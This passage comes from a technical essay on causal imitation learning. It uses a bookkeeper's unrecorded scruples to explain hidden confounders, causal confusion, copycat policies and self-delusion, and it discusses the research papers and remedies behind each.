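of all cases. This is largest, at 25 percent, when $t$ is one half. If only 10 percent of discrepancies involve a tenant's money, the clone wrongly writes off 9 percent of all cases. That is a smaller share of the total, but it is nine out of every ten cases in which a tenant had something to lose. A restraint that seldom needs to operate can thus be almost useless in the clone, even though the clone's overall rate of write-offs is exactly right.

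The damage also depends on how closely her choices follow the hidden fact. Write $W$ for a write-off and $T$ for a tenant's money. With no useful columns in the log, the clone's wrongful write-offs exceed hers by

$$P(W)\,P(T) - P(W, T).$$

If the calls mislead her one time in five, for example, she wrongly writes off 10 cases in 100. The clone still wrongly writes off 25, so the excess is 15. If her choices are unrelated to ownership, the excess is zero, as it was for the two bookkeepers with the shared login.

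A column only loosely related to ownership helps somewhat. Suppose that discrepancies are equally common in the deposit and repair accounts, and that tenants own the money in 80 percent of the deposit cases and 20 percent of the repair cases. A clone that uses the account column writes off 20 percent of the deposit discrepancies and 80 percent of the repair discrepancies. It wrongly writes off tenants' money in 16 percent of all cases, compared with 25 percent without the column. The account column is a *proxy* for ownership, a recorded variable that carries imperfect information about an unrecorded one, so using it reduces these errors but does not block the path.

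A column showing whose money it was would block the path completely, so the call and the scruples could stay unrecorded, like the car horns in the example by Kumor and colleagues. But if the software fills in that column from the findings of an investigation, it is still empty when the clone has to choose and can't serve as an input.

Fear of an audit can work the same way as the phone call if the auditors also correct bad write-offs. The company can block that path by adding the audit dates to the log.

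### When the reason is part of what is judged

Whether a motive is a confounder depends partly on which outcome someone cares about. The company's owner might want the bookkeeper to investigate discrepancies out of concern for the tenants, and give no credit for investigations that come from fear of an audit. Suppose concern moves her in half the cases, and she then always investigates. In the other half she feels only fear and investigates 40 percent of the time. Out of 100 cases, she investigates 70, and 50 of those investigations earn credit.

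Her concern now has arrows to both her choice and the outcome, because the owner's verdict depends directly on why she acted. No recorded variable lies between them. By Theorem 2 the outcome is not imitable, though it might be if the verdict depended only on what happened to the money.

The score the clone deserves is less clear. In the causal model, replacing the bookkeeper keeps her concern as a variable but removes its influence on the choice. A clone that investigates 70 percent of cases at random would investigate 35 of the 50 cases in which she felt concern. But a score of 35 would be credit for the feelings of someone who no longer makes the decisions. An owner who asked about the clone's own reasons might give it zero, and both scores are below the bookkeeper's 50.

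### Close matches without a guarantee

An imitator may still be able to match, or nearly match, an outcome that is not imitable in this sense in a particular office. Bareinboim and colleagues tested cloning on 10,000 randomly generated models for each of four causal diagrams. For a diagram that was not imitable, the clone's average outcome differed from the demonstrator's by about 0.19 percent. In the tail-light example, the difference was 50 percentage points.

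Hidden causes in random models seldom track the outcome as closely as the tail light does. This is somewhat reassuring for an engineer with a missing sensor, but it is weaker evidence about conscience, because a scrupulous person holds back precisely when an action would hurt someone. Her restraint is therefore likely to track the hidden harm much more closely than a random variable would.

Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) give a less artificial example in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*. They hid a four-legged robot's orientation from the imitators in simulated mazes, which breaks the formal condition for imitability. In a medium-sized maze, a clone with carefully chosen inputs still reached the goal in 78 percent of attempts, compared with 88 percent for the expert. The robot's position and movements apparently gave the clone most of the information it needed. How much information a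 log gives a clone about a bookkeeper's reasons would have to be assessed separately for each office.

Extra data about what happened after the action can sometimes produce a match as well. Zhang and colleagues look for a *surrogate*, a recorded variable through which all of the action's influence on the outcome passes. The learner then searches for a policy that reproduces the surrogate's usual pattern. In a test with images of handwritten digits, this method came within 0.06 of the demonstrator's distribution of outcomes, compared with 0.19 for ordinary cloning, on a measure where 0 is a perfect match. A company might try to use its record of refunds to tenants as a surrogate, but it would have to work out from the data how a new policy would change the refunds, and the missing ownership data could prevent that.

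A confounder may also be harmless because its two arrows never operate at the same time. Jamshidi and colleagues study hidden causes that matter only in some contexts. In heavy traffic, for example, the speed limit has no influence on how fast someone drives. Suppose the rental company requires an investigation of every discrepancy over $1,000, and an insurer covers tenants' losses below that amount. Then whose money it is doesn't affect the bookkeeper's choice above $1,000, and below $1,000 it doesn't affect whether a tenant loses anything. A clone with the amount column can match her results even though the ordinary diagram contains both arrows and fails the test in Theorem 2. Jamshidi and colleagues prove that deciding imitability in general becomes NP-hard once the diagram includes this kind of information, which means that no known method can solve every large case quickly.

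### Assumptions about the office and the demonstrator

All of these results require knowing the causal diagram, or at least enough of it to find the back-door paths, and the log doesn't contain that information. Two bookkeepers who differ in their scruples could produce the same 70 investigations and 30 write-offs as one bookkeeper who responds to phone calls. A clone would match the results of the office with two bookkeepers, but not those of the office with one. Tagor and colleagues also rely on a known diagram, which is reasonable for a simulator whose rules they wrote themselves. To draw the diagram for a person's conscience, someone would have to know which facts that person responded to, and those are often the facts missing from the data.

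The definition of imitability also compares the clone and the demonstrator under the same conditions. If the less scrupulous of the two bookkeepers retires, the remaining one investigates everything, but a clone trained on the old log still investigates 70 percent. Tests under the old conditions may not reveal such failures. In experiments by Tagor and colleagues, imitators that ignored hidden causes did about as well during training as those that accounted for them, but never reached the goal once the hidden wind in the ant-robot mazes had changed.

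Theorem 2 is about a single decision. Kumor and colleagues extend it to sequences, in which a later action can sometimes make up for an earlier mistake. A longer record may also reveal something about the hidden facts. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) distinguishes facts that only the demonstrator could see, which earlier events may help the learner infer, from facts hidden from both.

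Finally, a clone that matches human outcomes also matches human wrongdoing. The clone of the two bookkeepers takes tenants' money in 15 cases out of 100, and it is still a complete success by the definition of imitability. Bareinboim and colleagues explicitly assume that the demonstrator's performance is good enough.

They also describe a better method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which the learner considers what the demonstrator might have been trying to achieve and looks for a policy that does well by that standard. For the driver whose random slips spoil one action in ten, cloning scores 0.9. A learner that knows the general form of the reward, and that more of the measured quantity is better, chooses the right action every time and scores 1. For the bookkeeper's clone, the equivalent would be to tell the learner that a tenant's loss counts against it, information the log does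 not contain.

Unobserved confounders can make this method fail too. When the driver reacts to a hidden brake light and always chooses correctly, the recorded outcomes are good after both actions, so the standard calculation gives every policy a perfect score. The same could happen with the bookkeeper if the log also recorded whether tenants lost money. Every recorded write-off would have ended well, because she wrote off only the harmless half of cases. A learner that relied only on this record would infer that write-offs are safe and quicker than investigations. It would write off everything, and tenants would lose money in half of all cases, twice as often as with the ordinary clone.

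## How a clone mistakes a sign of restraint for its cause

A clone can fail even when the log contains the true cause of every action. Another column that never influenced the demonstrator may predict the action just as well, and the clone may learn to rely on it. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) named this fault *causal confusion* in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* and illustrated it with the example of a car.

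A neural network learns to drive from camera images that show the road and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. A second network of the same design learns from the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's recorded actions well. On the road, the second network brakes for pedestrians, while the first brakes only when the indicator is already on.

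The dashboard light is an effect of braking, whereas the tail light in the earlier example was a cause of the driver's action that the drone didn't record. Here the camera records both the light and the pedestrian who made the driver brake, so a good policy can be learned from the recordings. The learner finds it once part of the image is missing.

### Why tests on recorded data miss the fault

Engineers usually test a clone on held-out demonstrations, which are recordings they did not use in training. In both the training and held-out recordings, the driver's foot controls the brake indicator light. She keeps her foot down for a while when she brakes, so the light is on in almost every frame in which she is braking. When the clone drives, its own actions control the light. It brakes only if the light is on, and the light comes on only if it brakes, so the car never brakes.

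In the notation of causal models, $P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on})$ is close to 1. But if a passenger switched the light on by hand, the driver would ignore it, so $P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on}))$ is her usual rate of braking. Cloning estimates the first probability, but a clone in use needs the second. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner can get the second right only if it has the correct causal graph.

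"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" (de Haan et al., 2019) describes experiments that produced this fault deliberately. The experiments trained networks on demonstrations from MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and from three Atari video games. Some networks also received the demonstrator's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol on the screen. All the networks reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the networks with the extra input predicted held-out actions better than the others but scored worse when they played.

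The previous action was an artificial addition, but a driving system with a memory has much the same information. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One saw only the current view from above, and the other also saw the car's recent path.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
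| Perplexity on held-out data (lower means better prediction) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

History improved the predictions but cut the distance by almost half. The collision counts varied widely, so the difference in collisions is less certain. Wang and colleagues did not test whether causal confusion was the reason, but the pattern is the same as in Pong.

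### The copycat problem

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) studied what they consider the most common form of causal confusion, in which a policy learns to repeat the previous action. Suppose a recording of 600 moments shows a driver waiting at a red light and driving off when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action would be wrong only at the moment the driver sets off, so it would be more than 99.8 percent accurate on the recording. But if it controlled the stopped car, the car would never move.

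Wen and colleagues call this the *copycat problem*. They expect it when the demonstrator's actions are strongly correlated over time and the learner can easily work out the previous action from its inputs. The learner can do this even if its inputs contain no actions, because two successive camera frames show how the car has just moved.

Wen and colleagues looked for the copycat problem in six simulated robots by training a small network to predict each robot's next action from its previous nine. The clones were always more predictable than the experts. For a humanoid robot, the prediction error was almost 40 times smaller for the clone than for the expert. The more predictable a clone was relative to its expert, the worse it tended to perform, and some clones of a running robot never started to move. Wen and colleagues point out that all the experiments by de Haan and colleagues are copycat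 cases, so there was less evidence at the time for other forms of causal confusion.

### The compliance note

Something very like the dashboard light could easily appear in the bookkeeper's log, though neither paper discusses conscience, fear or reputation. Suppose the log now records whose money each discrepancy involves, and this is available before she chooses. Suppose also that she adds a compliance note for the auditors once she has decided to investigate. The note is a sign of her restraint but does not cause it.

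In an example with 200 discrepancies, 100 involve tenants' money. She investigates 95 of those and 5 of the others, and writes a note for each investigation. A clone that uses only the owner column learns these rates and assigns her choices an average log-probability of about −0.20. A clone that uses the note column predicts every choice and reaches the maximum of 0, so training favors the note.

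Whatever the particular numbers, no set of causes can predict her choices better than the note column does. She writes a note whenever she investigates and never otherwise, so the column records the decision itself, including any effect of a phone call or a bad mood.

The held-out months follow the same pattern, so the clone passes every test on recorded data. In use, nobody writes a note before the clone chooses, so the note column is empty on every line and the clone writes everything off. Tenants lose money in 100 cases, compared with 5 under the bookkeeper. If a human colleague has already added notes to some entries, the clone investigates those, and a supervisor who checks only those entries will find nothing wrong.

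The company can solve this problem by deleting the note column, because the owner column is enough. If the log had no owner column, deleting the notes would leave the unobserved confounder from the earlier example, and tenants would lose money in about 50 cases, which is better than 100 but ten times as many as under the bookkeeper.

She writes the note after making her choice, so a careful engineer would leave it out. Notes from earlier months are harder to rule out, because they were already on the account when she chose. If the same accounts cause trouble repeatedly, an old note predicts a new investigation, just as braking in one frame predicts braking in the next. A clone might then keep investigating the accounts that already have notes and never start on a new one.

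### Choosing among causal graphs

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose has two stages. In the first, the learner prepares a policy for every possible answer to the question of which inputs influenced the demonstrator. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ answers, so four columns (account, amount, owner and note) give 16. A single network can represent all 16 policies:

$$\pi_G(X) = f([X \odot G,\; G]).$$

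$X$ is the list of inputs, and $G$ is a list of zeros and ones, with one entry per input. Multiplying them entry by entry, written $X \odot G$, hides every input that has a zero in $G$. The network also receives $G$, so it can distinguish a hidden input from one whose value is zero. During training, the program picks a new $G$ at random for each example, and the network learns to predict the action from the visible inputs.

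The recordings can't show which of these policies is right, because the policies that use the note fit the recordings best. The second stage therefore gathers new evidence in one of two ways.

One is to ask the expert. The program runs the policies, collects the situations they get into, and picks those where their actions differ most. The expert says what she would do in each, and the program favors the graphs whose policies match her answers. In the bookkeeper's office, a typical case would be a tenant's money with no note. She would usually say she'd investigate it, which counts against the policies that depend on the note. Her answers may be more scrupulous than her ordinary conduct, though, because she knows someone will read them.

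The other way is a series of trial runs. The program runs one policy for a whole episode, records the total reward, and estimates how much each input helps. It then tries promising combinations of inputs more often. Because it estimates a separate weight for each input, it doesn't have to test every combination, and the 30 inputs used for Pong allow more than a billion.

If the bookkeeper's company used trial runs, it would have to accept some bad write-offs. It would also have to include tenants' losses in the reward. If it rewarded only the number of discrepancies closed per day, the policy that depends on the note would score better, because it writes everything off.

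In MountainCar and Hopper, both trial runs and expert queries identified the correct inputs. After only tens of trial episodes, the networks performed nearly as well as those that had never seen the previous action. The expert-query approach needed far fewer queries than DAgger, which took hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to earn similar rewards. Trial runs helped in the Atari games, but expert queries did not. The method works best when each input represents one thing. Mixing the MountainCar inputs together lowered the reward after expert queries from −140 to −165.

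Most of the benefit of de Haan and colleagues' method seems to come from its second stage. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) compared methods on 27 Atari games with the previous action shown on the screen, using a scale on which random play scores 0 percent and a human player 100. Without its second stage, de Haan and colleagues' method had a median score of 36.2 percent, below the 44.1 percent of ordinary cloning. An alternative that hides whole objects at random during training reached 51.2 percent. The paper also describes a clone that relied on the score display after training on ordinary Pong, with nothing added to the screen.

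Wen and colleagues avoid new trials by specifying in advance what the learner should ignore. A second network is trained to predict the previous action from the first network's internal features, and the first is trained to make that prediction harder. Because the previous and next actions are often the same, the method removes only the information about the previous action that is not shared with the next one. This improved performance on their simulated robots, but it requires knowing which correlate is misleading, and a company that knew this about its compliance notes could delete that column instead.

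### Larger models and more varied data

All of these early experiments used small networks. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, argue that larger models and datasets reduce the fault. They first built a toy version of the brake-light problem, in which the network's inputs are whether an obstacle is present, whether the brake light is on from the previous moment, and random noise. Deeper networks learned more quickly to brake for the obstacle and ignore the light. The simplest network made no progress, although it could have represented a perfect policy.

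More data can help in this problem because the recordings contain exceptions. When an obstacle first appears, the driver brakes while the light is still off. When it disappears, she releases the brake while the light is still on. A network can predict these moments only by using the obstacle, and a larger dataset contains more of them. The log with the compliance notes has no such exceptions, so a million more lines of the same kind would still favor the note. (An explanation written beside an entry might help to separate the two.)

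Yue and colleagues then trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on up to about 7,000 hours of human video-game play. The models received the video and the player's earlier actions. To test how much a model relied on the video, the researchers replaced some frames with frames from other scenes in the same game, kept the actions the same, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The predictions changed more in larger models and in models trained on more data, except with the smallest dataset.

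This suggests that larger models rely less on repeating earlier actions. They may still use the wrong part of the image, since a model that braked for a dashboard light would also react to a changed frame. The collected data also included human corrections, less than 1 percent of the total, from moments when an earlier model had got into trouble. These corrections could supply the exceptions that ordinary demonstrations lack.

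Robots trained on very large datasets still make this kind of mistake. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded episodes. Told to put a spoon on a towel, all three tried to pick up a Coke instead. Both tasks were in the training data, but they came from different sub-datasets. In a test with a real robot, the researchers paired one camera position with one instruction and a second position with another. When they gave the second instruction with the camera in the first position, the robot carried out the first instruction.

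Xing and colleagues blame the way the collection is put together. Different teams recorded the sub-datasets in their own surroundings, so the background reveals which sub-dataset an episode belongs to, and this in turn hints at the task. In a simplified model with two sub-datasets that have nothing in common, the link between relevant and irrelevant features has strength

$$\frac{4}{C + 4}$$

on a scale from 0 to 1, where $C$ measures the variety within the sub-datasets in bits. With no variety, the link is perfect. With 12 bits, it falls to 0.25. The number of episodes does not appear in the formula. If the rental company pooled logs from a careful branch and a careless one, and each used its own form, a clone could similarly learn to associate care with the form. More months from both branches would not help, but months in which they swapped forms would.

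Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, trained policies for a simulated robot arm on unlimited data, using scripts that imitate some features of human movement to generate new demonstrations throughout training. Policies that received a history of past states predicted the demonstrations better, yet could still perform worse. Rescaling some inputs also changed performance considerably, although it removed no information and hardly affected the prediction error. Park and Levine leave open whether history hurts performance because of causal confusion or because a policy with more inputs meets unfamiliar situations more often.

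*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the second explanation. The researchers trained a simulated robot to enter a password, a task that requires it to remember how many buttons it has pressed. When they added a training objective for tracking this number, the network tracked it better in the expert's recordings but much worse in its own attempts, and its success rate fell from 56 to 19 percent. Even training on the right variable can therefore fail when the demonstrations contain too few mistakes and recoveries. Giving the network only a few key past moments, such as each button press, worked better.

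Not all newer systems copy the previous action either. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that policies trained by ordinary regression rely on the previous action more than the demonstrators did, while diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random start, rely on it too little. Other misleading cues remain a problem, though. *What Matters, When?* (2026) describes robustness to irrelevant visual details as unresolved even in pretrained robot policies.

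Language models act on their own outputs, because every token they produce becomes part of the text they continue. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) varied the share of errors in a model's earlier turns and found that more past errors made new ones more likely. Larger models were no less susceptible, and among models that answer without a separate reasoning stage, the effect grew with size. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports a similar effect within single responses, again stronger in larger models.

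These experiments do not establish causal confusion, and *Reliability Scales Inversely* attributes the effect to the way models generate text, not to their training. But one possible explanation resembles the case of the compliance note. Early mistakes in human writing are a sign of a careless author, so predicting more of them is reasonable. When the mistakes are the model's own, the same prediction leads it to make more. A language model that kept the company's books might treat its own first bad write-off as a sign of an unscrupulous bookkeeper and go on to make the entries such a bookkeeper would make, although neither paper tested anything like this. The inference would often be sound for a human bookkeeper, because her past choices are evidence of her scruples.

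## Inferring a hidden restraint from a longer record of behavior

We can infer little about why the bookkeeper acted as she did from one line of the log, but we may be able to infer more from a year of lines. Suppose an agency supplies many bookkeepers, who also write invoices. Half of them always pad the invoices with charges for work nobody did, and half never do. The records list each person's invoices in order but don't indicate whether she is honest. A clone that receives only the current invoice learns to pad half the time, so over ten invoices it pads five on average, the same as the average across the bookkeepers.

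Over ten invoices, half of the people pad none, while the clone pads none with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.1 percent. If clients leave after a single padded invoice, the agency keeps half of them with human bookkeepers and about one in a thousand with the clone.

A clone that also receives the earlier invoices can avoid this. It learns each factor in

$$P(a_1, \dots, a_{10}) = \prod_{t=1}^{10} P(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

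The first factor is one half, and the rest are one, because each person pads either every invoice or none. The clone therefore decides at random whether to pad the first invoice and does the same on every later one, so half of its runs are clean. In effect, it has inferred from the earlier invoices a type of person that isn't labeled in the records.

The inference is more gradual when the types' behavior overlaps. Suppose a log is equally likely to have been kept by the scrupulous bookkeeper, who investigates every discrepancy, or by her colleague, who investigates 40 percent of them. After three investigations in a row, the probability that the log is the scrupulous bookkeeper's is $1/(1 + 0.4^3)$, or 94 percent, and the clone investigates the next discrepancy with probability 96 percent. A single write-off would show that the log was her colleague's.

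Researchers have studied this kind of inference mostly in games and simulated robots, so applying it to the bookkeeper's restraints is again an extrapolation.

### When a clone treats its own actions as evidence

Once deployed, the clone receives a history made up of its own invoices. Relying on them did no harm in the agency example, because honesty affected only what the bookkeepers did. Relying on its own past outputs causes errors when the hidden cause is a fact about the world.

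*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings that omit this knowledge learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model chooses, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half. It treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as if it had the expert's knowledge. Ortega and colleagues call this error *self-delusion*.

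The bookkeeper's clone could make the same mistake. Suppose an account is off by $180 every month for a year, and the money belongs either to the company all year or to a tenant all year. The bookkeeper learns which from a phone call in January, and writes the money off only if it is the company's. The clone gets no calls, so it decides at random whether to write off January's discrepancy. If it does, its input in February contains a write-off, which in the training data always meant that a call had cleared the money. It therefore writes off the discrepancy in February and in every remaining month of the year.

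To avoid the error, a learner has to treat its past actions as interventions, in the sense of the $do$ notation. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $s_i$ the situations, $a_i$ the actions and $\pi_E$ the demonstrator's policy. A clone trained on recordings alone implicitly uses

$$P(\theta \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\theta) \prod_i \pi_E(a_i \mid s_i, \theta)\, P(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, \theta).$$

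This is correct for a history that the demonstrator produced. For a history that the clone produced, the factor $\pi_E(a_i \mid s_i, \theta)$ must be removed, because the clone chose its actions without access to $\theta$. Only the effects of those actions are evidence about $\theta$.

The two formulas can lead to different decisions. Suppose the bookkeeper is slightly unreliable, and writes off company money 90 percent of the time and tenants' money 10 percent of the time. After a write-off, someone complains in 30 percent of cases if the money was a tenant's and in 5 percent if it was the company's. The clone writes off January's discrepancy and a complaint arrives. The correct formula raises the probability that the money is a tenant's from 50 to 86 percent, and the clone writes off February's discrepancy with probability 21 percent. With the extra factor, the clone's own write-off counts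 as nine-to-one evidence that the money is the company's, so the probability that it is a tenant's falls to 40 percent despite the complaint, and the clone writes off February's discrepancy with probability 58 percent.

The delusion is hardest to correct when the restraint is perfectly reliable. If she never made a mistake, the write-off would count as proof, and no number of complaints would outweigh it.

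Ortega and colleagues simulated the problem with a five-armed slot machine. One arm pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent, and an expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60 percent of the time. An imitator that treated its own pulls as evidence settled on a wrong arm in two of three 20-round runs. When the imitator treated its pulls as interventions, it ended up pulling mostly the best arm in all three runs.

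Six short runs are only an illustration. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar game over 2,000 rounds, with 100 trials for each combination of noise levels. In some settings, the imitator that relied on the expert's recordings repeated its first pull to the end and was right in only one-fifth of trials. A slight change in the noise could turn success into failure. In another experiment, a simulated running robot had a hidden target speed, and a clone with the last five steps as input did worse than a clone without them. This looks like the copycat problem, except that the true cause is missing from the data.

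The argument also applies to language models. Ortega and colleagues let $\theta$ stand for anything about a writer that the text omits, such as intention or emotional state. The user's words are evidence about $\theta$, unlike words the model generated. In their imagined example, a restaurant's chatbot guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu and then treats its own sentence as evidence about the menu. They expect this error to have little effect when the rest of the text is informative about the hidden facts, but they report no measurements on language models.

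One remedy is DAgger, in which the expert corrects the clone as it acts. The training data then include histories in which the clone's write-offs were unrelated to a phone call. Swamy and colleagues prove that learners trained on their own actions in this way can eventually match the expert on average, if the history comes to reveal the hidden fact and early mistakes are recoverable. At the rental company, though, someone would still have to take the phone calls and correct the clone every month.

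Recordings alone are generally not enough. If the bookkeeper investigated in January but the clone writes the money off, the rest of her recording no longer fits the clone's situation. A different recording that begins with a write-off may come from a year in which the money was the company's. Ortega and colleagues point out that more data would not help, because the same hidden fact shaped every recording.

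### Learning from how the world responds

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method that does not require an expert to answer questions. In the paper's example, a driver who has heard the weather forecast slows down for ice she can't see. A car that imitates her might infer from its own high speed that there is no ice.

The learner first acts in the environment without knowing the hidden fact, and trains a network to summarize what the environment's responses reveal about it. Because the learner's actions didn't depend on the fact, the network can't learn to use actions as evidence of it. The learner then applies this network to the expert's recordings to estimate the hidden fact in each, and clones the expert's actions with the estimate as an additional input. When deployed, the learner alternates between acting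 and updating its estimate. A car trained this way would infer ice from how its wheels grip the road, and then drive as the expert does on ice.

In the slot-machine game, ordinary cloning with a memory reproduced the deluded policy almost exactly, while the new method matched the correct one. Vuorio and colleagues also tested the new method on a simulated spacecraft whose engine controls might be swapped, a running robot with a hidden target speed, and a four-legged robot with a hidden goal. They report that it matched DAgger in two of the three tasks and came close in the other.

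They also prove that a learner can find the correct policy from recordings alone, but only under strong assumptions. The hidden fact has to stay constant within each recording, there must be infinitely many recordings of infinite length, and every action has to occur infinitely often in every situation within each one. An effective restraint violates the last assumption because it keeps some actions out of the record. If the bookkeeper never writes off a tenant's money, a learner can't find out from her log what happens when someone does.

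Trial runs could fill that gap, at the tenants' expense, but they would reveal only the facts her conscience responds to. Complaints depend on whose money the clone wrote off, so a learner can use them to infer ownership, but it has to infer her scruples from what she did.

### Separating a person's intentions from noise

A log may also contain disturbances that the demonstrator didn't know about. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* treats both problems together, using airline ticket prices as an example. The staff who set profit margins know about holidays and seasonal demand, which the data omit. Operating costs also affect the final price, but the staff don't know these costs when they set the margin. An imitator should try to infer the seasonal knowledge and ignore the cost fluctuations.

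The framework assumes that the recorded action is the intended one plus noise:

$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u_t^{o}) + u_t^{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $u_t^{o}$ is what the expert knew and the imitator doesn't, and $u_t^{\varepsilon}$ is noise that neither knew. The noise also affects the situations, so an ordinary clone learns part of the noise as if it were the expert's policy.

The solution comes from econometrics. An *instrument* is a recorded variable that is related to the situation but not to the noise, and that influences the action only through the situation. The framework uses the older part of the history, $h_{t-k}$, on the assumption that noise from $k$ or more steps ago is unrelated to present noise. The learner looks for a policy $\pi_h$ that satisfies

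$$\mathbb{E}[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}] = 0.$$

Among all cases with the same older history, the policy's actions must be right on average. The noise averages out because it is unrelated to that history.

Suppose the bookkeeper's conscience requires her to spend two hours on every discrepancy. In half of all months, a software fault she doesn't notice creates four extra discrepancies and deletes twelve hours from her time sheet. A busy season also brings more discrepancies two months later. The four kinds of month (with or without the fault, and with or without a busy season two months earlier) are equally common.

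| Two months earlier | Fault this month | Discrepancies | Hours recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | No | 8 | 16 |
| Busy | Yes | 12 | 12 |
| Quiet | No | 4 | 8 |
| Quiet | Yes | 8 | 4 |

A straight line fitted to these points suggests that she spends only half an hour more for each additional discrepancy. Comparing months by the season that preceded them gives a better estimate. Months that follow a busy season average 10 discrepancies and 14 recorded hours, and months that follow a quiet one average 6 of each. The difference is 8 hours for 4 discrepancies, or two hours per discrepancy. The fault doesn't distort this comparison because it is equally common after both kinds of season.

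The algorithm does something similar with neural networks. One network learns to generate the latest $k$ steps from the older history, and the policy then trains on these generated steps instead of the recorded ones. In tests on a simulated ticket market and three simulated robots, ordinary cloning did little better than random actions, with or without a memory. A method that removed the noise but ignored the expert's extra knowledge did better, and the new algorithm did best. Its advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer, and with a $k$ of 20 in the ticket market, it did about as well as the method that ignored the expert's extra knowledge.

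Part of the remaining error does not go away with more data. For an expert who acts deterministically, the framework bounds the loss in total reward over $T$ decisions by

$$T^2\,(c\,\varepsilon\,\nu + 2\delta).$$

The first term combines the training error $\varepsilon$, the weakness of the instrument $\nu$ and a constant $c$ that depends on the noise. The second, $\delta$, measures how much of what the expert knew can't be inferred even from the whole history.

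The bookkeeper's motives belong to $u_t^{o}$, since she acts on them. The method finds the policy that best predicts her intended action from the history. It doesn't identify her motives, because different motives that lead to the same actions give the same policy. It also requires noise that adds to the action, which suits a number of hours better than a choice between writing off and investigating. The method needs a value of $k$ too, which the data generally can't confirm. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) describes earlier instrumental-variable methods as designed for short-range confounding. If an unnoticed influence lasted for the bookkeeper's whole career, none of the older history would be free of it.

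### Mistakes that later decisions can correct

Suppose the bookkeeper first flags a discrepancy as urgent or routine, depending on a phone call, and makes the final entry a week later. If a bank statement that identifies the owner arrives in between, the clone can base the entry on the statement alone. The clone's flag may be wrong, but the tenant loses nothing if the flag matters only through its effect on the entry.

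Kumor and colleagues turned this idea into a test for whether a sequence of actions is imitable. The test starts with the last action and checks whether recorded variables block the back-door paths to the outcome. It then puts the clone's version of that action into the causal diagram and moves to the one before it. An action passes if its paths are blocked, or if it no longer affects the outcome once the clone takes the later actions.

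The order matters because checking each action against the demonstrator's other actions can give the wrong answer. In one of the paper's examples, two hidden coins are flipped. The demonstrator's first action copies the first coin. A recorded signal then shows whether the coins differ, and her second action copies the signal. The outcome is good if her two actions differ exactly when the second coin shows heads, and her actions always meet this condition. The recorded variables pass an older version of the back-door test for both actions. But a clone has no access to the first coin, so its first action is a guess, the signal no longer helps it, and it gets the good outcome half the time.

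The test becomes impractical when a task has thousands of steps and every earlier step might matter. Tagor and colleagues therefore use a sliding window, assuming that no influence reaches back more than $k$ steps and that the causal structure is the same throughout. They work out the right inputs for a short sequence and reuse them for the whole task. They combine these inputs with algorithms that also learn from their own attempts. One such algorithm gives a reward of 1 to the expert's recorded steps and 0 to the learner's, so that the learner tries to return to situations the expert would have been in.

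In a large maze, the best of these algorithms reached the goal in 58.9 percent of attempts, compared with 55.9 percent for the expert and 39.8 percent for a clone with the same inputs. Windows of 1 to 10 steps worked best, and most of the methods did much worse with no history or with 100 steps. A short window makes sense for a robot, because its next movement depends on its present position and speed. But what a person did about a temptation two years ago may reveal more about her conscience than the last ten entries in the record.

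### Restraints that seldom operate

A restraint leaves a trace only when there is something to restrain. In the agency example, every invoice was an opportunity to cheat, so one invoice was enough to identify the type. Most decisions at work involve no such temptation. If 1 decision in 500 does, the chance that a record of 100 decisions contains at least one is

$$1 - \left(\frac{499}{500}\right)^{100} \approx 18\%.$$

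A window of ten decisions contains one about 2 percent of the time.

Suppose that temptation arises in about one of every 500 decisions, and that half of the bookkeepers always give in to it, half never do, and they otherwise act alike. After 100 clean decisions, the probability that a bookkeeper is honest rises only from 50 to 55 percent. Reaching 95 percent takes about 1,500 clean decisions. Records from many bookkeepers help a learner discover that there are two types, but they add no evidence about which type kept a particular short record.

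Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that dishonest acts are visible in the log. If the log doesn't show whose money was involved, a write-off that took a tenant's deposit looks like any other write-off. A clean record also doesn't show whether someone passed up a chance to steal out of conscience or because an audit was due.

### Whether fear and reputation are worth recovering

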